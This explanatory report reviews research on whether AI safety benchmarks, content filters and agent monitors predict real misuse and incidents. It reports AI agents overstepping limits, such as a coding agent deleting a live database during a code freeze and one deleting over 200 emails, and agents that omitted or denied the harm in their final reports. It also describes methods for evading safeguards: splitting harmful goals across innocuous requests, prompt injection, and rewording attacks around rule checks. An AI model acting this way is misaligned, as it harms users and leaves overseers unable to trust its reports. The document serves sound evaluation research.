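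Representatives introduced H.R. 9333 on June 18, 2026, and H.R. 9477 a week later. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The House science committee approved a similar earlier bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), five days after its introduction, but Congress never enacted it.

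## What AI safety benchmarks test

Public records of AI misuse are too incomplete for anyone to calculate how much real misuse a safeguard would block. Researchers can still check whether the benchmarks' test cases resemble the misuse on record.

### What 210 safety benchmarks contain

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail scores. They also sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk they look for. Most of them, 170 (81%), test only for risks that researchers already know about, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of a known risk, for example by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Only seven look for risks that safety testers have overlooked or not foreseen.

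The 81% is less worrying for misuse, because phishing, fraud and propaganda are all known risks. A benchmark limited to known risks could still predict protection well if its cases resembled real attempts. The greater concern is that 89% of the benchmarks use a fixed dataset and 68% test only single exchanges, while real attackers change their wording and keep trying.

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching papers from major AI conferences and a preprint library for safety-related keywords. Two authors labelled ten benchmarks separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle the labelling rules. The team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each person's labels. After 160 benchmarks, further batches revealed no new patterns, so the team stopped at 210. The sample is therefore not random, and the team describes its counts as indicative trends. Its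 definition of safety also includes bias and privacy, so many of the 210 benchmarks have little to do with misuse.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels. In most of the benchmarks that don't make this distinction, a model could lose as many points for writing a rude joke as for writing working malware.

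### From a refusal to a harm

A refusal rate is an indirect measure of real-world harm. Benchmark designers write prompts to represent a broad idea, such as "helping criminals", then label the model's replies and combine the labels into a score. Yu and colleagues call this a proxy of a proxy. Even if every label is right, a bad reply causes harm only if someone asks for it in real life, uses it and succeeds.

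They illustrate the later steps with a rough estimate of what copyright violations might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Share of queries that use a known jailbreak pattern | 1% |
| Share of jailbroken copyright requests that succeed (from a benchmark) | 0.6% |
| Share of violations that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
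| Typical court award | $31,591 |

The product of these five numbers is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The benchmark supplies only one of them, and the others are much less certain. Most awards in the team's data fall between $345 and $2.9 million, and that spread affects the estimate far more than any likely change in the benchmark score would. The typical award is also a midpoint on a logarithmic scale. A few huge awards pull the average well above it, so the expected cost is probably higher than the estimate.

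A similar calculation for fraud would need how many requests come from fraudsters, how many of the answers they use, and how much each victim loses. The public records contain none of these figures. The calculation would also need to account for fraudsters who rephrase their requests or switch to another model when a safeguard improves.

### Few agent benchmarks test a malicious user

An AI agent can send a phishing email as well as write it, but few safety benchmarks for agents focus on misuse by the user. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 of these benchmarks by where the danger comes from, and in only four does it come mainly from a user who asks for something harmful. In the largest group, of 13 benchmarks, it comes from malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails or other material that the agent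 reads, so the user is the victim. Others test how groups of agents interact, or whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target or resists being shut down.

One of the four is AgentHarm, which has 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. To complete a task, an agent has to use several simulated tools in the right order. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed about half of the harmful tasks without any jailbreak. This is evidence that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out as an agent. But because the tools are simulated, completing a fraud task doesn't show that the fraud would have worked on a real bank or victim.

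Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use simplified test environments of this kind. Only two give more weight to more severe failures, and 24 don't measure whether the agent can still do useful work. Li, Fung and colleagues also point out that nobody has validated these benchmarks against real incidents.

### Risks that developers, researchers and journalists record

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that AI developers and researchers write about with the harms that reach the news. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, to study the risks developers describe. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks drawn from 43 published frameworks, and the harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

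| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

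Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which account for about half of the incidents. Researchers wrote much more about slow, society-wide harms that rarely appear as a single news event. Malicious use made up a larger share of the incidents than of the risks either group wrote about, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot.

The evidence for a blind spot is much stronger for developers than for researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. A researcher who names fraud and climate damage once each also isn't predicting that they will happen equally often. The developers' figures come from only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, because most cards had no section on risks and most of the rest had only a blank template. Many of the 9,668 contain text copied from other cards, and the comparison counts every copy. Many of the models are also small and specialised, so their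 developers may have had little reason to think about fraud. These figures don't measure the content of benchmarks directly, but people who rarely write about misuse are probably less likely to test for it.

The incident column also depends on which catalogue is used. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of Rao and colleagues' incidents, disinformation and surveillance another 7%, and hacking and weapons at most about 2%. *RiskNet* (2026), a newer collection of incidents from the news, uses similar categories and puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 18% and fraud at 12%. A safeguard that blocks scams well but hacking badly would score much better on the first catalogue than on the second. Neither catalogue measures the true frequency of misuse, partly because counts based on news reports don't adjust for how widely people use AI (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI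 incident monitoring*, 2026).

### One request and many sessions

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests mostly use single, openly harmful requests, while real attackers often split their work into small, harmless-looking tasks spread over several sessions. It cites a group that applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each stage of recruitment. No single request gave the group away, because an honest applicant might also ask for help with a cover letter or an interview question.

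They also cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he didn't ask how to build a bomb. A filter strict enough to block the fireworks question would also block many innocent people.

A score on single requests may reveal little about whole operations. As an invented example, suppose a filter blocks 95% of openly harmful requests, which gives it a benchmark score of 95%, but only 1% of requests that look harmless. Suppose also that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through.

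- A fraudster who needs answers to 20 harmless-looking requests gets all of them 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so the filter stops 18% of such operations.
- An attacker who needs one answer to an openly harmful request, and can reword it 20 times, succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the filter stops 36%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. This makes rewording less effective than the example suggests. The provider may also notice repeated blocked requests and close the account. A benchmark of single requests does not measure this, so it can underestimate a developer's full set of safeguards as well as overestimate it.

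Testing whole operations requires deciding where one begins and ends, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an unsolved question for incidents. Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for misuse spread over many requests. They generated about 4,800 questions on biology and others on cybersecurity, then kept only those that weak models got wrong, several strong models agreed on, and a model with strict safety training refused. About 1% of the questions remained, including 50 on biology. Some models that refused nearly all of these questions when asked directly still gave substantial help when the attacker split the task into innocuous parts. Filters that read one request at a time had trouble detecting this, while defences that considered a user's earlier requests looked promising.

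The benchmark tests the right unit, but its questions are not a sample of real misuse. Brown and colleagues chose them because they were hard and a cautious model would refuse them, so the results show that such attacks can work but do not measure how often people try them.

### What benchmark developers say about their own tests

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them working in industry. The interviewees said that benchmarks should ideally measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help hold developers to account. But those in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with user logs, user feedback and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and didn't use published benchmarks.

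Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. Another had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone used it. One interviewee thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

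The five interviewees were recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the field. Their benchmarks mostly concerned bias, toxicity and mental health, and developers who work on hacking or weapons may behave differently. The interviews don't show that companies' internal tests predict misuse better, and outsiders can rarely check because companies seldom share those tests.

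### Benchmarks as stress tests

Much of this criticism assumes that a benchmark should resemble real misuse, but benchmark designers can reasonably reply that they never meant it to. Car makers crash cars into walls at high speed to learn what happens in the worst cases, although few journeys end that way. Some AI harms are severe enough that a safeguard has to stop the first attempt. A benchmark built to match a catalogue of incidents with no biological attacks would have no questions about biological weapons, and it would miss the failures that matter most.

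A stress test also needs fewer cases than a random sample of real conversations. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one useful test of a safeguard, while a benchmark can contain hundreds. Because a benchmark's cases stay the same, a developer can run them before and after an update and see which answers changed.

This defence supports using benchmarks to find weaknesses. If a model gives dangerous help on a realistic test request, the developer has found a weakness to fix, even if such requests are rare. A developer can also reasonably refuse to release a model that does badly on the most severe requests, although a good result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

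The defence also supports comparing two versions of a safeguard within one category of harm. If the test requests are similar enough to real ones, the version that is better at blocking phishing requests will be better whatever share of real incidents involves phishing. Some evidence suggests that such comparisons give similar results in different settings. Li, Fung and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, across simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work.

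A small improvement in a benchmark score may be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey.

Many existing benchmarks are also poor stress tests, since most ignore severity and some use tasks that are too easy. Brown and colleagues found that, after a simple jailbreak, most weak models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a popular benchmark. If an attacker can get the same help from a weak model, a stronger model's refusal prevents little harm.

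The defence also does not justify reading a score of 95% as the share of misuse a safeguard would block. If the designers chose the cases for difficulty or severity, the average does not measure how often attackers would succeed.

Ranking models on overall safety is also hard to defend. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings on one widely used bias test were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, so a model might score higher by reasoning better rather than by being less biased. All of these benchmarks used single exchanges, so the study doesn't show whether tests with longer conversations would agree better.

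Li, Fung and colleagues compared how four benchmarks ranked agents and found no sign that the rankings agreed. GPT-5.4 completed only 4% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, but essentially every AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. Grok 4.20 completed 74% of the harmful tasks, the most of any model, but had the best result on AgentDojo, where 40% of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is weak evidence against any of the benchmarks, because they test different abilities and because ten of the twelve models scored zero on one of them, so it could barely rank them.

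Even on a single benchmark, the overall ranking of models can depend on how much weight each category of request gets. Yu and colleagues say that weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is preserves the ranking, but this is guaranteed only within a category. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of harmful requests on average across four categories, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, refused 83%. After weighting, Opus would fail to refuse about 20 harmful requests in every 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because Llama refused more requests for sexual content, by far the most common of the four categories. Weights based on misuse incidents could rank Opus above Llama again.

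## AI incidents replayed and rebuilt as tests

Researchers can test a safeguard on a past AI incident in two ways. If the conversation was published, they can replay it and see whether the safeguard raises an alarm, as a 2025 study called RealHarm did. If only a description survives, they can rebuild the situation and see what a current model does, as a 2026 study called ROGUE-AI did. Like the smart-contract study, and unlike an ordinary benchmark, both take their cases from reported events. But neither team set out to collect cases of people using AI to harm others. RealHarm mostly covers chatbots that embarrassed the companies running them, and ROGUE-AI covers agents that caused harm by mistake or because somebody attacked them.

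### RealHarm and its 68 conversations

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked how many recorded chatbot failures existing filters would have prevented. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other public sources. They required credible evidence that an incident happened and a public copy of all or much of the text conversation. The failure also had to be capable of harming the organisation running the chatbot, through bad publicity, legal trouble or lost money. Only 68 conversations met these conditions. In one, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist.

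The team then wrote a corrected version of each conversation. They kept the user's messages unchanged, had GPT-4o draft new replies for the chatbot, and edited those drafts. A good filter should flag the original but not the corrected version, so the 68 pairs measure a filter's false positive rate as well as its detection rate.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems, filters that companies place around a chatbot. For comparison, they instructed three general-purpose language models to do the same job.

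| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 | False positive rate as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) | 40% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) | 15% |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) | 46% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) | 33% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) | 3% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) | 29% |
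| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) | 40% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) | 33% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) | 4% |

The figures in the last column are false alarms divided by all alarms, not false positive rates. For LLM Guard, that is 35 of 87, or 40%. Dividing by the 68 corrected conversations gives its false positive rate, which is 51%. The mistake makes LLM Guard and Lakera look better than they were, and every other system that raised a false alarm look worse.

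The filter with the highest detection rate is no longer an obvious choice once false alarms are counted. LLM Guard caught three-quarters of the failures but also flagged half of the corrected conversations. Lakera flagged 38 originals and 33 corrected versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Azure's filter caught about half of the failures with one false alarm.

Even the corrected rates may be too low for some filters. When a filter couldn't take in a whole conversation, the team checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the original, but only the chatbot's messages in the corrected version. A filter that reacted to a rude question therefore got credit for a detection in the original, but couldn't lose credit for reacting to the same question in the corrected version because the team didn't check it there.

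### Why the filters missed so much

Content filters don't check for many of these failures. More than a third of the failures involved false or invented information, and a filter with no source of facts cannot detect that a calmly worded sentence about a politician is false. Others were chatbot replies that took no account of what the user had said, or that contained promises the company had not authorised. As with smart contracts, coverage is low partly because the filters have a narrow scope, but Le Jeune and colleagues don't report how many of the 68 failures each filter was designed to catch.

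The general-purpose models had an advantage. The team gave them a list of hazards it had drawn up from the same incidents, while the commercial filters mostly used their own makers' lists. The models' better results may therefore come from better instructions as well as greater ability. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the incidents, which were public and in some cases famous, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot denying the Holocaust in 2016.

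A count of incidents is also a poor measure of how much damage the filters would have prevented. About 69% of the incidents led to no change in the chatbot, while 12% led the company to shut it down. A figure weighted by financial loss would depend almost entirely on one case, in which Google's Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in a promotional video and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value.

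For misuse, the most important limit is the kind of incident in the collection. Only 15% of the incidents, or about ten, involved intentional abuse, which the paper describes mainly as users tricking a company's chatbot, for example into offering free products or swearing. This is very different from using a model to write phishing emails. A criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot has no reason to publish the conversation, and the victim is usually someone other than the company that runs the chatbot, so such a case would rarely have met the team's conditions. The paper gives no separate detection rates for abuse, and ten cases would be too few for a reliable one.

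The researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and had a commercial interest in showing that existing filters fall short. By April 2026, Giskard (2026) was advertising its own filter and claiming that up to 40% of the requests blocked by generic filters are false positives. The RealHarm table mislabels this same ratio, false positives as a share of all blocked requests. The conflict of interest doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and competitors can check them because the conversations and code are public. The researchers say that RealHarm is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark.

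### The same filters on ordinary benchmarks

RealHarm's results are more informative when compared with benchmark scores for the same filters. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports such scores, and three of the systems it tested also appear in RealHarm. Its benchmark was run in January and February 2025, shortly before RealHarm appeared, and used 330 openly harmful requests, 330 harmless ones, 330 borderline ones and more than 5,000 jailbreaks.

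| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged | RealHarm failures caught | RealHarm corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 83% | 12% | 75% | 3% |
| Lakera | 67% | 78% | 10% | 56% | 49% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 80% | 0% | 76% | 51% |

The first two results columns in the paper's main table appear to be swapped. The table shows LLM Guard catching 80% of direct requests, but the paper's breakdown by category shows it catching almost none. The figures above reverse the two columns to match the breakdown.

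Gemini's detection rate was fairly similar on the benchmark and on RealHarm. Lakera's fell by at least 11 points, but its false positive rate changed far more, rising from 10% to 49%. One likely reason is that the benchmark's harmless requests were easy to classify, such as what to do about a snake bite, while RealHarm's corrected conversations often contain a hostile or provocative user.

The two teams' results for LLM Guard differ so much that the teams probably tested different parts of it. LLM Guard is a collection of separate detectors, and Mariaccia and colleagues describe it as focused on jailbreaks. Comparing a benchmark score with an incident study therefore requires knowing which settings each team used, as well as which product.

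An older set of scores allows a closer comparison. *Legilimens* (2024) gives the miss rates of three filters on eight public test sets. Four sets contain text from users, including two on hate speech. The other four contain chatbots' replies, some along with the user's request.

| Filter | Caught in four tests of users' text | Caught in four tests of chatbot replies | Caught in RealHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
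| OpenAI Moderation | 38–99% | 13–20% | 12% |
| Perspective | 22–96% | 0.4–9% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8–86% | 35–64% | 43%, with Prompt Guard |

A company that relied on the best hate speech score would have expected OpenAI's filter to catch 99% of failures, although the filter also flagged 55% of the harmless text on that test. The tests of chatbot replies came much closer to the RealHarm results and mostly ranked the three filters in the same order. RealHarm consists of chatbot conversations, so this is evidence that a benchmark can predict performance on real incidents when its cases resemble them. That evidence is thin because it covers only three filters, and their makers may have updated them between the two studies. *ShieldLM* (2024) adds a little support. On three of its four test sets, Azure's filter scored higher than OpenAI's and Perspective at identifying unsafe replies, and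 it was also well ahead of both in RealHarm.

Filters have improved since then, at least on benchmarks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that the best ones caught 93–96% of harmful content. Specialised filters did as well as general-purpose models and typically ran about five times faster, which reverses the 2025 finding that general models were far better. But *BELLS-O* used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, so the filters would probably score lower on messier conversations.

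Some filters may also score well because the test questions are familiar. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on prompts from public benchmarks and on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 had a gap of only 6.5 points. The new prompts may have been harder, but Granite's small gap suggests that difficulty alone does not explain Qwen's drop. Developers may also have trained their filters on famous incidents, so tests built from those incidents have the same problem. A date hold-out, which tests a filter only on material that appeared after its training data was collected, would help in both cases.

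### Test prompts written from incident reports

When no record of the conversation survives, a researcher can use a language model to reconstruct what the user might have typed. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) did this for incidents in education. A keyword search of two incident databases returned about 250 incidents. Ninety concerned child safety, and 13 of those described a person interacting with AI in an educational setting. Kong used a small language model to generate five harmful requests that the user might have made in each of the 13 incidents, based on its title and description, for a total of 65. Kong also generated 65 safe requests.

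Three versions of Llama Guard caught 48–51% of the harmful requests. For example, all three missed a request for the answers to science questions before an exam. Their overall accuracy was 67–72%, which implies that they wrongly flagged roughly a tenth of the safe requests.

These users were trying to do something wrong, so the cases are closer to misuse than most of those in RealHarm. But 37 of the 65 requests concerned cheating, and many of the rest concerned inaccurate knowledge or a lack of critical thinking. Llama Guard's training covered a general list of safety risks, and much of the test may have fallen outside that list. The requests are also guesses about what real students typed. Kong's method preserves the subject of an incident but may change how hard the request is to recognise.

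The setting in which people use a model is even harder to put into a prompt. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, argues that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. This could happen if a school deploys the model without configuring it for children's ages, or if a company offers it to vulnerable users as a companion. A test of single prompts would miss both problems. But classifying incidents can only show how harm arose, and researchers still have to run a safeguard on those incidents to learn what it would have caught.

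### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take actions as well as write text. An agent may read files, run a program and delete a database, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Replaying the recorded commands would not show whether a current model would choose them.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates incidents so that a model has to make the decision again. They collected 253 reports of agent incidents first published between January 2025 and October 2026, then had AI agents check each one against the most detailed source available. The agents corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. According to one headline, for example, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster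 investigated and blamed human error. Researchers who score safeguards against uncorrected news reports could count incidents that never happened.

After these checks and some exclusions, 199 incidents remained. From these, AI agents built 108 test environments covering 96 incidents, with invented data and no connection to real services. All but two rebuilds came with at least one matched control, normally a copy that lacks only the cause blamed in the report. The difference between the two versions estimates how much that cause matters:

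effect of the blamed cause = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five models in the main test, caused the reported harm in 64 of 357 runs with the blamed cause present (18%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%). The estimated effect is the difference between these two harm rates, about 18 percentage points. The control runs are needed because the task itself might cause some of the harm.

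To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues required a reckless script to cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control, and a careful script to cause none in either. They also had a model from a different company review each rebuild. They used ordinary code to check the files, messages or payments for harm after each run, because agents often gave false or incomplete accounts. In 77 of the 136 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent left out or denied the harm in its final message.

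### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, SaaStr. SaaStr had told the agent many times not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent. According to the report, the deletion happened because development work used the same database as the live site.

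In the rebuild, an agent has to fix a broken search page during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to a project file, the tests and the live site share a database. The tests start by recreating one of its tables from scratch, so an agent that fixes the page and then runs the tests, as a careful programmer normally would, deletes 1,206 live records. The control is the same except that the tests use a temporary database.

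Across the five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This is good evidence that a shared database can cause such a deletion, but it doesn't prove what happened at Replit, because Wang and colleagues had no access to the company's logs and few public reports name the model involved.

Results varied widely between models around the average of about half. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in its six original runs or in 60 more. The team also ran two commercial coding tools three times each: OpenAI's Codex CLI, using GPT-5.6-sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both asked for permission and deleted nothing in every run. A developer needs to test its own model and product, because an average across five models may not apply to either.

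### How often the rebuilt incidents happened again

Across all 108 rebuilds, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. Each rebuild puts the agent in a situation that has already gone wrong at least once, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary tasks end in harm.

Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89% of its rebuilds, but this includes much more than the main test.

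| Result | Rebuilds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, clear statistical difference from the control | 32 | 32 (30%) |
| Main test, some harm but no clear difference, or no control | 25 | 57 (53%) |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 | 80 (74%) |
| Harm only in later rounds, usually after changes to the rebuild | 16 | 96 (89%) |
| Never reproduced | 12 | |

A single harmful run counts as a reproduction. The team also kept trying after the main test, by switching to older models, giving agents more turns or restoring details of the original product. These changes had to fit the published report, and the team also applied them to the controls, so they were a reasonable way to test whether the reported event could happen. But the 89% doesn't measure how current models behave. In the main test, the five models together reproduced 53% of the rebuilds, and only 30% met the team's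 statistical standard.

The result of a rebuilt test also depends on who builds it. Another model recreated 11 of the incidents without seeing the original versions. The harm rates were similar, with 11 harmful runs out of 30 in the new versions and 11 out of 33 in the old ones. But the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. Rebuilds may therefore be more reliable for estimating an average harm rate than for predicting whether a model would repeat a particular incident.

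Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The same model could therefore have a very different harm rate on a catalogue with a different mix of incidents.

Recall of news coverage doesn't seem to explain the results. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each of the 108 rebuilt incidents, the models correctly identified only 12. The five tested models repeated the harm about as often in those 12 as in the other 96.

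Rebuilding each incident as a test cost about $3.28, including runs on the five models, whereas Li and colleagues needed more than a person-year of work for their Java test cases.

### Demonstrated attacks and harms in the wild

ROGUE-AI's most useful result for judging benchmarks comes from its catalogue of 199 incidents. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a commercial product. Another 72 caused harm outside a demonstration or test, and these differ greatly from the demonstrated attacks.

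| | Demonstrated by researchers | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| Involved an attacker | 88 (99%) | 10 (14%) |
| Prompt injection | 76 (85%) | 2 (3%) |

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. Most of the harm in real incidents involved no such attack. Agents deleted the wrong files, sent the wrong amount of money, or took drastic steps that nobody had authorised. In one case, an agent lost track of an instruction to suggest deletions but not make them, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

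A perfect defence against prompt injection, with no other safeguards, would have stopped 85% of the demonstrated attacks but only 3% of the incidents that caused harm in the wild. The difference comes entirely from the mix of incidents. Many agent benchmarks concentrate on prompt injection, so a high score on one of them would be weak evidence of protection against the accidents in this catalogue.

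Such defences may still be worth the money. Researchers usually report the weaknesses they find, and companies may fix them before criminals can use them. A successful data theft may also go unnoticed, while a user whose photographs disappear is likely to complain in public.

The 72 incidents do not include the catalogue's ten campaigns against agents, which security companies described in threat reports. At most four of these campaigns can have been prompt injection, because the whole catalogue has 82 prompt injection incidents and 78 are in the table above. Adding all ten would raise the share of prompt injection from 3% to at most 7%. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Neither the missing campaigns nor the labelling disagreements are enough to remove the contrast.

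However, the share of eligible incidents involving attackers fell from 79% in 2025 (50 of 63) to 43% in the first ten months of 2026 (59 of 136). The mix of incidents also differs between catalogues. Of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 92 (19%) are safety failures without an adversary, according to Wang and colleagues. The two projects collect different kinds of records, so this doesn't show that either is wrong. But a company could get very different coverage figures for the same defence depending on which catalogue it chose.

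### Defences tested on the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the rebuilds with defences in place, most of them taken from the incident reports or the companies' own fixes. With a defence, the five models caused harm in 1% to 7% of runs. These rates are low, but the team tested the defences on the same incidents they were designed for.

For some rebuilds, the team changed the attack to get round the defence. The most common type of defence checks an agent's actions against rules, such as a list of permitted websites or a spending limit. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 runs with these checks (4%) and in 98 of 352 runs with the altered attacks (28%). In one rebuild, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the altered attack asked for the balances as an attached file. The two percentages come from different sets of rebuilds, so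 the gap isn't an exact measure of the changes' effect. It still suggests that replaying an old attack can greatly overstate protection against attackers who adapt.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions prevented all harm in 135 runs. But the simulated user approved only what the task required, while a real person might click "yes" without reading. Confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. The two GPT-5.6-luna figures cover different tasks, so it is unclear how much confirmation interferes with useful work.

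When the team later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident versions of 30 rebuilds. The team excluded these and 15 others affected by a setup error, and found harm in 12% of incident runs on the remaining 63. Counting the 30 blocked rebuilds as harmless would lower the rate to about 8%. Researchers who study the whole system would want to count such blocks as successes, but they would also need to check how often the filter interrupts harmless work.

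### Deliberate misuse

ROGUE-AI excludes incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, because the agent's own mistake did not cause the harm. That rule is sensible for studying agents' mistakes, but it removes the cases a study of misuse would need. Most of the attackers left in the catalogue are outsiders who turn an agent against its owner. Safeguards against these attackers protect the user, so they differ from the safeguards needed to stop a user's own misuse.

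RealHarm's cases of intentional abuse are too few and too mild to show how much real misuse filters would block. Its coverage figures of 10% to 76% measure how often filters detected chatbot failures in early 2025. These figures could underestimate how much misuse filters would block, because openly criminal requests may be easier to recognise than false statements. They could also overestimate it, because a criminal can rephrase a request after each refusal, while most of the chatbot users in RealHarm were not trying to get past a filter.

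No published study appears to have tested safeguards against a catalogue of real, deliberate misuse, probably in part because providers rarely publish attackers' requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers a similar subject but uses invented cases. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some involve prompt injection, and others involve users who split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions.

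The benchmark is useful because it measures when a monitor raises an alarm as well as whether it does. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the victims' passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 25 might prevent the theft, but one at message 71 is too late. An alarm at message 1 doesn't count either, because the agent has not yet done anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only if the first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal.

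The usual measure of a monitor is how often it gives a harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, with both picked at random. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored the harmful one higher about 95% of the time for split-up requests and 99% of the time for prompt injection. But every monitor was poor at timing its first alarm on split-up requests. A study of real incidents that counted any alarm as a success would therefore overstate how much harm the monitors could prevent. The researchers expect even their own results to overestimate safety, because real attackers can invent methods that the benchmark doesn't contain.

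## Test scores compared with behaviour after release

The most direct way to check whether a safety test predicts a model's behaviour is to record the test result before release and measure what the model does afterwards. Replays of recorded incidents can't provide this check, because they start from cases that have already gone wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made the comparison at OpenAI for several versions of ChatGPT. They measured how often the models broke OpenAI's content rules or misled users in ordinary conversations. Few of those users were trying to harm anyone, so the study is only indirect evidence about misuse.

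### How deployment simulation works

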